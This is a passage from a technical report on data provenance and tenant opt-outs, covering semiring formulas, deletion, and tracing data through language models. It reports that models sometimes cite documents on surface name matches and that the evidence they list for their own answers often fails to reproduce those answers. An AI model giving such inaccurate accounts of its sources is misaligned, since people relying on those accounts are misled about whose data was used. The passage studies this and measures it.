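a + bc → 0 + (0 × c) = 0

Rook Properties disappears from the results, although Chloe's row is still in the database.

The charity never has to run the query again. *Provenance Semirings* proves that replacing letters in the source tables before running the query gives the same outcome as replacing them in the result afterwards, provided the replacement respects addition and multiplication. Deleting a row means replacing its letter with 0, which does respect them. The charity can therefore compute the formula once, while it still has everyone's data, and decide about deletions later. Amsterdamer and colleagues point out that the method updates the provenance along with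 the result, so the charity can process one opt-out after another.

One formula covers every combination of opt-outs. A redundant join in a poorly written query can add terms such as 2ad, but under any set of deletions the formula still becomes zero exactly when the answer would disappear.

The letters stand for rows, which don't always correspond one-to-one with people. If Amina appears in three rows, the charity has to set three letters to 0. If Ben's note also describes his flatmate Farah, and the charity wants to remove the note when either of them opts out, it can replace b with bf, where f stands for Farah. The answer's formula becomes a + bfc, and setting either b or f to 0 removes that route. The charity still needs another way to discover that Farah is in the note.

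For one short query on a small database, deleting the row and running the query again is easier than storing formulas. Stored formulas are more useful when an organisation keeps many results, or has to check old ones after the sources have changed. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested a similar method on a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, built from 300 medical abstracts. Each of the graph's 24,381 items carried a list of alternative sets of evidence, much like why-provenance. An item survives a deletion if at least one of its sets is untouched. Finding which items survived across the whole graph took between 1 and 21 milliseconds. Choudhary kept at most eight sets per item, so the system could wrongly discard an item whose only surviving set had been left out, but the limit could not make it wrongly keep one. The timings don't show whether the lists were accurate,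 which is uncertain because a language model wrote many of them.

### When deleting data adds an answer

The method works because the queries so far are monotone, meaning that deleting a row can remove answers but never add one. A formula attached to each existing answer therefore covers every possible effect of a deletion.

Now suppose the caseworker asks which landlords have *no* reported failings. The database takes a register of landlords and subtracts the ones that the earlier query found. Rook Properties is on the register, but the earlier query found it, so the database leaves it out of the answer. If Amina and Ben opt out, the earlier query no longer finds Rook Properties, so deleting their data adds it to the list of landlords with no reported failings.

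This is correct by the never-stored comparison, since a system that never had the two notes would also list the company. But a caseworker could easily read the list as a recommendation, so the charity would do better to describe it as a list of landlords with no failings in its current records.

Before the opt-outs, Rook Properties wasn't in the answer, so it had no formula that could have revealed the problem. Lineage doesn't help much either. Suppose Fern Lettings is on the list because nobody has complained about it. Cheney and colleagues explain that, under the original definition, the lineage of a row that survives a subtraction includes everything in the list being subtracted. Fern Lettings would therefore have Amina, Ben and Chloe in its lineage, though none of them mentioned it. Trio, a database system for uncertain data, instead records only the surviving row, here the company's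 entry in the register. The charity couldn't tell from either record that two opt-outs would put Rook Properties on the list.

*Different Differences in Semirings* (Suciu, 2024) shows why the obvious repair, adding subtraction to the algebra, can fail badly. Often the algebra tracks only whether a row is present (1) or absent (0). Two reasons for a row's presence count the same as one, so 1 + 1 = 1. With ordinary subtraction, taking 1 from both sides would give 1 = 0, and present and absent would be the same.

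Geerts and Poggi (2010), in *On database query languages for K-relations*, instead proposed a weaker operation called monus. It works in semirings that have a natural order, where x is at most y if adding something to x gives y. In these semirings, y monus x is the smallest amount that, added to x, gives at least y. For whole numbers, 5 monus 3 is 2, and 3 monus 5 is 0. A semiring in which monus is always defined is called an m-semiring. Badia, Kolaitis and Noguera (2025), in *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings*, rely on monus to extend a central theorem about query languages to annotated databases.

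A stored formula that uses monus can give the wrong answer if it is simplified before its letters are replaced with numbers. If r stands for the company's row in the register, its formula on the new list is r monus (a + bc). Polynomials form an m-semiring, but monus works on them one term at a time. Since r has no term in common with a + bc, nothing is subtracted and the formula simplifies to r. The charity would conclude that Rook Properties has a clean record, although three notes in its database show otherwise. Suciu credits Geerts and Poggi with noticing the underlying problem, which is that replacing letters after the query no longer gives the same result as replacing them before it. The charity can avoid this by storing the expression unsimplified and evaluating it only after replacing the letters with numbers.

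Two other proposals avoid monus. *Reconcilable Differences* lets rows carry negative whole numbers as well as positive ones, so subtraction is always possible. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep a row only if it doesn't appear in the subtracted list at all. In simplified notation, their formula is r × [a + bc = 0], where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. The bracket stays unresolved until the charity decides whose data to keep.

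| Formula for Rook Properties on the "no failings" list | With all three notes | Without Amina's and Ben's |
|---|---|---|
| r monus (a + bc), simplified too early | 1 (wrong) | 1 |
| r monus (a + bc), worked out at the end | 0 | 1 |
| r − (a + bc), with negative numbers | −1 | 1 |
| r × [a + bc = 0] | 0 | 1 |

The −1 makes sense in bookkeeping, but a company can't appear on a list −1 times, so someone still has to decide how to interpret the result. The unsimplified monus and the bracket agree here, but they can differ when the database counts duplicates. If the register listed Rook Properties three times by mistake, monus would give 3 − 2 = 1 and leave it on the list. The bracket would still give 0, which is what the charity wants, because one complaint should be enough to keep a landlord off the list.

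Monus can also make the provenance depend on the order of the database's operations. Suppose the annotations are levels of trust, 0, ½ or 1. Multiplication takes the lower level, addition takes the higher, and y monus x is 0 if y is no higher than x and otherwise y. The charity fully trusts its register (1) but only half trusts a complaint (½) and a table of which landlords operate in Leeds (½). Subtracting the complaint from the register gives 1, and joining the result with the Leeds table gives ½. If the register and the complaint are each joined with the Leeds table first, both have level ½, and subtracting one from the other gives 0. Databases choose between these orders for speed, so two identical questions could have different provenance. Suciu proves that no finite set of extra rules would preserve every rearrangement that is valid for ordinary tables with duplicates.

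Amsterdamer and colleagues called their own version "probably not the last word", and researchers have not settled on a single definition since. The bracket seems the most useful option for opt-outs, but it requires the charity to keep a formula for every landlord on the register, including those not currently in the answer.

### Totals and counts

Totals pose a different problem. Suppose the notes record how long each tenant has waited for a repair: Amina nine weeks, Ben four and Chloe six. The total is 19 weeks. If Amina opts out, the row giving the total should change to 10 weeks rather than disappear.

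One solution is to store every total that could result, each with the combination of people that produces it. Three people need eight totals, and the number doubles with each new person. Amsterdamer and colleagues proved that the original framework can't handle totals while keeping the property that makes deletion work, so they attached provenance to the numbers inside the row as well as to the row itself. The charity would store:

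a⊗9 + b⊗4 + c⊗6

The symbol ⊗ links a number to a letter that doesn't have a value yet. When the charity sets a to 0 and the other letters to 1, the expression equals 10. The expression stays short because it has one term per person.

Later steps can use such an expression too. If the caseworker wants to know whether the tenants of two landlords have waited equally long, the database stores the comparison as part of the formula, because the two totals aren't yet fixed. It evaluates the comparison once the letters have values. Even with these comparisons, the formulas grow only polynomially with the size of the database.

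What the database needs to record about each row depends on the calculation. For a maximum, it only needs to record whether the row is present, because counting the same nine-week wait twice doesn't change the longest wait. Counting it twice does change a sum, so a sum needs annotations that track how many times each row appears.

Another approach is to treat provenance as dependency analysis, a technique from programming language research. For each part of a result, software lists every input that could affect it, so that changing any other input leaves that part unchanged. This works for both subtraction and totals. An exact list is impossible to compute in general, so practical methods list too many inputs. For opt-outs, that is safer than listing too few, because the charity would recheck some answers unnecessarily but wouldn't miss one that needed changing. It would still have to rerun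 the query to find the new answer.

### The cost of keeping the record

A database can work out provenance while it runs each query, or later, when someone requests it. Cheney and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches. The eager approach slows down every query and takes up space, but the record remains usable if the sources later change. The lazy approach adds no work until the charity needs the provenance. Software then builds a reverse query, which for Rook Properties would search the source tables for complaints about the company and for unrepaired houses that it owns.

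Reverse queries are harder to use when the result contains numbers that don't appear in the sources. In an example from the survey, a query finds the average price of boat tours to each destination, keeps the averages above $250, and returns only $300, without the destination. No tour costs $300, so the system needs the intermediate table that links $300 to Monterey to find the two Monterey tours, at $400 and $200. It can store that table in advance or recompute it. Cui and Widom compared several ways of storing such extra tables. Keeping a full copy of the sources makes tracing easiest, because the system never has to query them again, but it takes the most storage and adds to the work of keeping everything up to date.

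Opt-outs are a reason to use the eager approach. If the charity erases Amina's row in May, a reverse query in June can't show that an answer in April relied on it, but a formula saved in April can, because it still contains the letter a. A formula for a total also contains her nine weeks. The charity can't exempt these records from erasure merely because they are about provenance. Replacing a with 0 and saving the simplified formula removes her, but it also removes the evidence that her data was used.

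The formula's size depends heavily on how the system writes it. Suppose 100 tenants have complained about Rook Properties and the query joins the complaints table to itself. The polynomial has 5,050 different terms when multiplied out, but it fits on a few lines when written as the square of a sum of 100 letters. Published measurements of the total overhead are hard to find. Course slides by Gatterbauer, in *Principles of scalable data management*, repeat a figure of about 30% from a 2017 talk by Val Tannen, one of the inventors of provenance polynomials. The figure is for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between organisations that stored its provenance as a graph. One research system is a weak basis for predicting the overhead at a charity or a hospital.

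### Removing an answer instead of a source

When someone opts out, the charity knows which source to remove and has to find out what happens to the results. In the reverse problem, which is much harder, someone must choose which source rows to delete to remove a particular result. This reverse problem is usually called "deletion propagation", but Amsterdamer and colleagues use the term for updating results after a deletion.

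Suppose a court orders the charity to stop its database from naming Rook Properties. To make a + bc equal 0, the charity has to delete Amina's row and either Ben's or Chloe's. Deleting Ben's row would lose a report of an unrepaired house, while deleting Chloe's would lose an ownership record that other answers may depend on. Buneman, Khanna and Tan studied how to choose deletions that remove either the fewest source rows or the fewest other results.

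For both goals, they found that the difficulty depends on which operations the query combines. If there is no join, every witness is a single row, so the only option is to delete them all. If there is a join but the query never merges rows, each result has one witness, and the charity can check the effect of deleting each row in it. Software can solve both cases quickly. When a query combines a join with a union or with dropped columns, a result can have many witnesses, and there can be several ways to break each one. The problem is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The charity's query is of this kind, but with only three rows it can be solved by hand.

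Buneman and colleagues use the example of an office where staff belong to groups and groups have access to files. An administrator wants to stop one employee from opening one file without affecting anyone's other access. The administrator has to remove either the employee or the file from each group that links them. Removing the file may cut off colleagues who need it, and removing the employee may cut her off from other files. With enough groups, these choices can encode any instance of a logic problem known to be NP-hard. Just deciding whether a solution without side effects exists is therefore NP-hard, even with only two tables and a short query.

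Their proof that deleting the fewest rows is hard is less discouraging in practice. For queries that combine joins with dropped columns, the proof uses a query that joins more tables as the problem grows, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a short, fixed query. Many real joins also match rows on a unique identifier, and Cheney and colleagues report in their survey that both problems become manageable if the result keeps the identifiers of all the rows it came from.

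The charity never has to solve the reverse problem to honour an opt-out, because Amina's request determines which rows to remove. Even under the court order, blocking the company's name in the output would usually be better than deleting tenants' reports.

### Starting from text

Everything so far assumes that the facts are already in tables, but the charity's notes are ordinary writing and have to be turned into rows. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, used a language model to do this. It extracted short statements from passages and quoted the words that supported each one. A separate program found the exact position of every quotation. The language model then translated each question into a database query, and an ordinary database engine ran it and returned the answer with its polynomial. A user could trace each letter in the polynomial back to the original words.

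They tested this on 400 questions that require combining facts. The system produced a complete trace from answer to text for 311 of them (193 of 200 in one collection and 118 of 200 in the other). The model was shown the expected answers and the relevant passages while it built the graphs and queries, so these figures don't measure how well it would handle new questions.

The errors are more informative. When asked which country a film's director came from, the system correctly answered India, but the word it quoted, "Indian", described the film rather than the director. When asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, it gave the right year from two well-supported statements, but its query never checked that the company had published the game. In both cases the polynomial accurately recorded what the database did. The mistakes happened when the language model read the text or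 wrote the query, and the algebra doesn't cover either step.

In another case the system gave no answer, because it had stored the same man under two identifiers and the join failed. An empty result has no polynomial, so the researchers had to find the cause by inspecting the graph. The charity could have the same problem if Ben wrote "12 Mill Lane" and Chloe wrote "12 Mill Ln". The two rows wouldn't match, so the formula would be a instead of a + bc. When Amina opted out, Rook Properties would disappear from the answer, even though Ben's and Chloe's notes still supported it.

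## Can database provenance follow data through a language model?

Database provenance works because each operation in a query has a known rule for combining the letters attached to its inputs. When the charity's assistant writes "Rook Properties" after reading three notes, it performs no join or union, so there is no rule to apply.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can inspect its arithmetic and could try to carry the letters a, b and c through it. But the arithmetic mixes almost everything with everything else. Most language models are transformers, which move information between words through a mechanism called attention. Each position in the text takes in a weighted mixture of earlier positions. According to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), attention draws at least a little on every input, so every word of the answer would end up carrying every letter.

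The charity also can no longer set a to 0 and read off the result. It must run the model again to learn what the assistant would have written without Amina's note. Silvello points out that methods for sharing credit along chains of provenance work only inside curated databases that record provenance. A RAG system can cite a retrieved record only if it is designed to keep the link between that record and the generated text.

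The charity could count everyone in the context as a contributor, have a database compute the answer, or rerun the model on smaller contexts until it finds a witness.

### Counting everyone in the context

Information-flow control is a computer security technique for tracking data as it moves through a system. Software labels each piece of data, and when a step combines several inputs, its output receives all their labels. Security engineers mostly use the technique to keep secrets out of public outputs, but a label can also identify a person.

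*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models by giving each response the labels of every message and tool description the model received. The paper calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it the only safe assumption at present, because nobody knows how to carry labels through a model more precisely.

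Suppose the assistant's context contains the notes from Amina, Ben and Chloe, plus one from Grace about a broken lift and one from Hamid about his deposit. The answer "Rook Properties" then carries all five names, although Grace's and Hamid's notes have nothing to do with it.

The rule includes everyone whose data entered through the context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for programs that call language models and proves a guarantee of this kind, known as noninterference. Roughly, changing data that carries a certain label can't affect outputs that lack the label. Because models are partly random, the guarantee concerns the probabilities of outputs. It doesn't cover anything an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

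Noninterference resembles the never-stored comparison, but it covers only labelled data. If Ben's note were labelled only with his name, the software would fail to track Farah. Labels on the context also don't cover what the model learned in training.

The rule's weakness is label creep, in which labels accumulate and never disappear. If the assistant saves its answer and reads it next week alongside four other tenants' notes, the new answer carries nine names. Eventually, most answers may carry most tenants' names. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the design of agent systems and measured how labels spread. System size and tool allocation made a substantial difference, but no design fully prevented label creep. They conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

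Label creep gets worse when one label covers a whole file. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for AI agents, keeps labels on files after a command ends so that later sessions inherit them, but it gives each file a single label. If the charity exported every complaint to one spreadsheet, an agent that needed only one row would pick up the labels of everyone in the spreadsheet.

Listing too many names does little harm if the charity only wants to find saved answers that Amina's note might have influenced, because it can regenerate all of them, including some that never depended on her note. But the same list would mislead Hamid if the charity gave it to him as an explanation, because his dispute about a deposit did not shape an answer about repairs. The charity could truthfully tell him only that the model had his note in its context. If label creep has put Amina's name on nearly every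 answer, searching for affected answers is no longer useful either.

### Removing unnecessary labels

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that first works out which messages influenced a response, then generates a new response from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, because the model had no other messages in its context. Grace's and Hamid's names would disappear from the charity's answer.

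To handle opt-outs, the charity would also have to keep a record of the original context. Given all five notes, the analysis might select Amina's and discard Ben's and Chloe's as unnecessary. If Amina then opts out, a system that kept only the shorter context would have nothing left to answer from, even though Ben and Chloe had supplied enough evidence.

Sightline, Xu and colleagues' tool, removes labels without generating a new response. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures the attention from the output to each input, separately for every attention head. A head is a component with its own set of attention weights, and the model Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. A simple statistical classifier then estimates whether the output used the input. Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on examples labelled by three other language models, because strong attention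 doesn't prove that the output used an input. In one case, the model attended to a marker separating two parts of the prompt, but its output didn't depend on the marker.

They also proved that weak attention doesn't show that an input went unused. A small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention, but a large change can also alter the attention itself. In an example they constructed, changing an input that received about two billionths of a head's attention reversed the output. Nor does an input have to be unused for its removal to leave the output unchanged, as the three overlapping notes showed.

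Neither kind of evidence can prove that an input went unused, so Sightline offers a statistical guarantee. Xu and colleagues set its threshold to miss about 1% of genuine uses on average. They tested it on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, using four small models: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a separate test on an agent using Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of genuine uses.

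The average is a poor basis for promises to individuals. It is taken over call sites, the places in a program where code sends a prompt to a model, and Xu and colleagues note that misses at the same site tend to occur together. A tool that missed every use at one site in a hundred and none elsewhere would still meet the 1% target. The charity's assistant might have only one call site, and the charity wouldn't know whether the tool missed every use there.

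Sightline also missed more uses when the model was confident. In an analysis of Qwen3-8B, with the threshold set to allow 5% misses overall, it missed 10.1% of genuine uses among the most confident fifth of outputs. The model is likely to be confident when it copies a landlord's name from a clear complaint. If the charity can tolerate a few misses, Sightline could leave it with fewer answers to recheck, but Sightline can't show that a particular answer didn't use Amina's note.

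### When the assistant searches more than once

An agentic version of the assistant might first find Ben's report about 12 Mill Lane, then search for the owner of that address and find Chloe's note. If the software drops older notes to save space before the model writes its answer, a record of the final context would include Chloe's note but not Ben's report, so the record has to cover the whole run.

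A passage can even guide a search without containing any part of the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One of the first passages it found named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed her name for the search that found a passage stating her party.

To see how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored each document on whether deleting it made the answer or the next search worse, or made the agent need more turns. This score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model given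 only the question and that document.

In 35.7% of the comparisons, a document gave no help on its own but deleting it made the run worse. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce 35.6%. Only 3.3% of documents helped on their own, so almost any document whose deletion caused harm would fall into this group. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer. The experiment shows that what an agent reads early often changes what it does later, but it doesn't show that a third of documents are essential steps toward the answer.

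Their evidence about names is more direct. The agent's next query repeated 6.1% of the names and topics that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones, compared with 1.5% of those found only in irrelevant documents. A tenant's note could likewise influence a search by supplying a company's name or an address.

Labels can follow this kind of influence if the software also tracks decisions. *SPA* (2026), a security system for agents that keep data between queries, gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that determined whether it runs. If the assistant searched council records only because Amina had mentioned mould, the results would carry her label, even though they contained nothing she had said.

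Several tools already record whole runs. *Atlas* (2026) describes two: PROV-AGENT, which links an agent's prompts, model calls, data and later tasks in one structure, and AgentTrails, which turns logs into graphs of how tool calls and files depend on each other. Such records would show the charity every step that received Amina's note. They are less useful for following one claim after a model has paraphrased it, merged it into a summary or saved it to memory. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), describes this as an open problem for long runs. Until someone solves it, the charity has to fall back on combining all the labels at each model call, and labels can accumulate over the many calls in a long run.

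### Letting the database compute the answer

The model breaks the chain of provenance when it combines facts, so another option is to have a database combine them, as El Amrani and Galárraga's GraphRAGProv does.

This suits opt-outs well. If Amina and Ben report the same fact, GraphRAGProv keeps two copies with separate identifiers, so the charity can delete Amina's without losing Ben's. The charity could also have the model read one tenant's note at a time, so that each extracted fact would need only the labels of the people in that note. Matching "12 Mill Ln" to "12 Mill Lane" would still require comparing notes, so the charity would have to record which notes led to each match.

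Misreading a text affects exclusion less than accuracy. If the model misunderstands Amina's note and extracts a false fact, that fact still carries her identifier, so the charity can delete it. Missing a fact is worse, because Amina's opt-out could then remove an answer that should have survived. The same would happen if the two addresses failed to match.

The supporting evidence is limited. El Amrani and Galárraga obtained complete traces for 311 of 400 questions, and some of those traces were for correct answers based on misread text. Of the other 89 questions, 73 got no answer and 16 got an answer whose provenance the system couldn't decode. The model's access to the expected answers would also break the separation between tenants, because a fact that appears to come from Ben's note could have come from the expected answer.

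Without that help, a system might answer far fewer questions. El Amrani and Galárraga cite results from KAG, a similar system that answered from its graph in 33%, 34% and 18% of cases on three question sets. When its graph yields nothing, KAG retrieves text instead, and the charity would then have no polynomial for the answer.

One of the 400 questions also shows why human judgement is a poor substitute for a trace. The question was where the river that the Caledon flows into has its source, and answering it was supposed to take two passages. GraphRAGProv found both facts in one of them. Someone crediting sources by hand would probably have named both passages, although the query used only one.

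*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gives a mathematical design for this division of labour. A fact is certified only if a source directly supports it or it follows from certified facts by stated rules. Everything else is a hypothesis, including anything a language model proposes, and no similarity score or model output can certify it. The language model's only task is to put certified facts into words. Wang and Wu prove that replacing every learned component would leave the test for certification unchanged, although it could change which certified facts the system finds.

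Their proof that the derived facts are true assumes that the source facts are correct, which they won't be if a model misreads a note. The rules also exclude negation, so the framework can't derive that a landlord has no reported failings. Wang and Wu regard NeSy-RAG, by Gann and Gertz, as the closest working system. It turns retrieved chunks into small programs in the logic language Prolog and traces each step of the reasoning to its source.

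If the charity can express a question as a query over reliably extracted facts, this is the best of the three options for excluding one person, because it can calculate the effect of an opt-out without running a language model. But caseworkers also ask for summaries of difficult cases or advice on what to try next, and it is hard to see how a database could compute those.

### Finding a witness by rerunning the model

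Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, test which parts of a model's input are enough to reproduce its answer, without examining the model's internals. They have worked with journalists who need to find the names of officers in police use-of-force records, where checking one answer can mean reading dozens of pages. Their software, BLIP, looks for a short extract to make checking easier.

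For a text T, a question Q and a model's answer A, a selection of sentences P from T is a **verifiable provenance** if the same model, given only P and Q, produces A or an answer with the same meaning. Such a selection is a witness established by experiment. A second model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

P is **minimal** if removing any single sentence changes the answer, and **strictly minimal** if no smaller selection from P reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues describe a four-sentence text where sentence 1 alone reproduces the answer, as do sentences 1, 2 and 3 together, but no other selection short of the whole text does. The selection of three is minimal because removing any one sentence changes the answer, but it isn't strictly minimal because sentence 1 alone is enough.

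A long text has far too many selections to test them all, and even removing sentences one at a time is slow. On scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP works in two phases instead:

1. **Prune.** The software cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer returns. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points.
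2. **Refine.** Starting from the end of the remaining text, the software removes one sentence, then two, then four, as long as the answer survives. When a removal changes the answer, it restores those sentences and goes back to removing one. It repeats the process until a full pass removes nothing.

With gpt-4o-mini, the recommended version cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds on average. The witnesses contained 3% to 11% of the text, depending on the collection. Lin and colleagues also tested BLIP on questions about tables, where the correct source rows were known. It found exactly those rows for at least 96% of the questions.

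Asking the model for its evidence works much worse. Lin and colleagues asked three models to list the sentences they had based an answer on, then tested whether those sentences reproduced it. The last column of this table shows the results, and the other two show the effect of adding text back to a witness.

| Model | Larger selections that reproduced the answer | Questions with an unbroken path from witness to full text | Model's own evidence reproduced the answer |
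|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.7% | 97.7% | 65% |
| gpt-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% | 74% |
| gemini-2-flash | 88.0% | 96.7% | 53% |

These models are well behind the best current models, which may do better. Still, a charity that asked its assistant whose notes it had used would need to check the reply.

A witness that reproduces an answer doesn't necessarily support it. When Lin and colleagues looked for a paper's publication year, one witness was an entry in that paper's reference list for a different paper published the same year. Sometimes a model can give the answer without any text. In experiments on memory and retrieved passages, Abbas and colleagues found that models asked without any context still produced the value for 10% to 60% of the claims that had depended on the passages. In such cases, BLIP could remove every sentence and still get the same answer.

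### Who is missing from a witness

BLIP would probably rank Amina's note first for the caseworker's question, because it links Rook Properties directly to ignored repairs. The model reproduces the answer from that note alone, so BLIP stops without testing Ben's or Chloe's notes. The result omits both, although together they form another witness.

If pruning had kept all three notes, the result would depend on their order. Suppose the notes appear in the order Amina, Ben, Chloe, with one sentence each. The software starts from the end, removes Chloe's note, then Ben's, and has to keep Amina's, so the result is {Amina}. If the notes appeared in reverse order, it would remove Amina's first and have to keep the other two, so the result would be {Ben, Chloe}.

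A version of BLIP searches for several witnesses by splitting the text in half, testing each half, and continuing to split the promising halves. Finding up to five witnesses raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. Lin and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds every witness. In the landlord example, if Amina's and Ben's notes are in one half and Chloe's is in the other, the search finds Amina's note in the first half and nothing in the second. It returns to a combined section only when neither half works alone, so it misses the combination of Ben's and Chloe's notes, which also works.

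A witness is therefore useful for checking an answer, but it can't serve as a list of people to notify or as evidence that everyone else's data was irrelevant.

### From a witness to an opt-out

A witness without Amina doesn't guarantee that the charity can remove her note and get the same answer. Even if Ben's and Chloe's notes reproduce the answer on their own, the assistant's context will also contain everyone else's notes, and that extra text could change the answer.

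The inference would be safe if the task were **strongly monotonic**, meaning that adding any other part of the original text to a witness still gives the same answer. This follows from the algebra for the simple database queries in the landlord example, but someone has to test it for a language model.

Some questions fail the test even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the caseworker asks for the median wait for a repair, and Amina has waited nine weeks, Ben four and Chloe six. Chloe's note alone gives the correct median of six, so it is a witness without Amina's note. But if Amina opts out, the median falls to five. Lin and colleagues warn that minimal witnesses are less useful for questions involving averages, negation or conditions on totals. When a question depends on comparing numbers, they recommend having a model translate it into SQL and using ordinary database provenance.

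To test how often the property holds, Lin and colleagues took a witness for each question and made 100 larger selections of varying size by adding other sentences from the text at random. On average, between 88% and 94% of these selections reproduced the answer, as the table shows. Across individual collections, the figure ranged from 81% to 98%. These figures measure the share of selections that reproduced the answer, although they present them as percentages of strongly monotonic tasks. A question is strongly monotonic only if *every* larger selection reproduces the answer, so the share of strongly monotonic questions could be much lower.

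They also tested **weak monotonicity**, which requires only that there be at least one order in which the rest of the text can be added to the witness, a sentence at a time, without changing the answer. This held for about 97% to 99% of questions. It ensures that a minimal witness is also strictly minimal, but it doesn't help Amina, because adding sentences in that order may never produce the context without her note.

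If that context behaves like a randomly chosen selection, the charity would be wrong 6 to 12 times in 100 when it assumed that nothing would change. The real rate could be lower, because removing one note leaves most of the text in place, while many of the tested selections were much shorter. It could also be higher for notes as important as Amina's.

Instead of relying on this inference, the charity can ask the question again without her note, which takes about as much work as answering it the first time. It can do this even after erasing her data, provided it still knows which saved answers had her note in their context. Random variation is a small problem if the charity sets the model to choose the most probable word each time. When Lin and colleagues repeated questions 50 times with this setting, the most common answer accounted for at least 97% of the runs on average, ignoring differences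 in wording.

The rerun should include the search as well as the model, because removing Amina's note frees a place in the context for another chunk. BLIP covers only a single call to a model, and Lin and colleagues leave longer workflows to future research. If the answer came from an agent, the charity would have to go back to the first search that returned Amina's note and replay everything after it.

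## How well can attribution methods identify the passages that influenced an answer?

Rerunning a question without Amina's note shows whether the answer changes, but not how much each note contributed to the original answer. Attribution methods estimate this, usually by scoring every passage in the context. Depending on the method, this takes anywhere from no extra runs of the model to one run for every possible combination of passages. In general, these methods are fairly good at finding a passage that was enough to produce an answer on its own. They are much worse at showing that a passage had no influence, which is often what someone who has opted out wants to know.

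### Citations written by the model

The simplest method is to have the model cite its sources as it writes. Wallat and colleagues found that Command R+ sometimes cited documents that contained a matching phrase but no evidence. They then pasted the phrase into a document the model had previously cited for something else, and the model cited that document for the phrase 55% of the time. Some systems search for matching documents only after the model has finished its answer, so their citations can't show how the model produced it.

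Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal process that leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite a document. They asked it simple questions twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this affected its tendency to start a citation. An important early step was matching the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that citing can be triggered by a separate process that runs alongside answering.

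Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. On 6,808 harder questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. If the charity's model also relies on matching names, a caseworker who asks about Rook Properties might get a citation to Chloe's note, which names the company, but not to Ben's, which gives only an address.

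Training can improve citations. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to link each citation marker to the meaning of its document, which improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier method. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and label them as quotation, compression or inference. The model outperformed 14 others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a dataset built for this task. Models were good at identifying quotations but struggled with inference, which is the only way Ben's and Chloe's notes support the answer about Rook Properties. Both papers scored citations on whether they pointed to suitable evidence, so a high score doesn't show that the evidence influenced the answer.

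*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tries to measure influence directly. The model ends its answer with a list of the information it relied on, and the researchers count how often the list omits something that influenced the answer or includes something that didn't. An omission would be more serious for Amina. However, the tests use either one piece of information or two or three that conflict, so they don't cover notes that agree, as the tenants' notes do.

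### Entailment checks

An entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, can compare an answer with its sources without rerunning the original language model. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) uses a common rule under which a citation is correct if it meets two conditions. The cited sources must together entail the sentence, and either the source in question must entail it alone or the other cited sources must fail to entail it without that source.

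If the assistant cites only Ben and Chloe, both citations pass, because neither note supports the answer without the other. If it cites all three tenants, only Amina's passes. Ben's fails because his note isn't enough alone and the answer still follows from the other two notes. Chloe's fails for the same reason. The assistant would therefore score lower for citing everyone whose note supports the answer than for citing Amina alone.

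Small details of such rules affect the results. Mody found that an earlier version of the code could accept a citation even when the cited sources together did not entail the sentence. Correcting this lowered the measured precision of citations to uncompressed documents from 0.56 to 0.51 on one dataset, although the answers had not changed.

### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes when software removes one passage:

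score of note i = log p(answer | question, all notes) − log p(answer | question, all notes except i)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the exact answer it wrote. Software can calculate p by feeding the finished answer back into the model, which is faster than generating a new one. For n notes, this takes n + 1 runs, one with all the notes and one more for each note, with that note left out.

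When Amina's, Ben's and Chloe's notes are all present, an ideal model gives each a score of zero, because removing any one note would not change the answer. Based on her score, the charity could truthfully tell Amina only that the answer would be the same if her note alone were removed.

Some of leave-one-out's cost is avoidable. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

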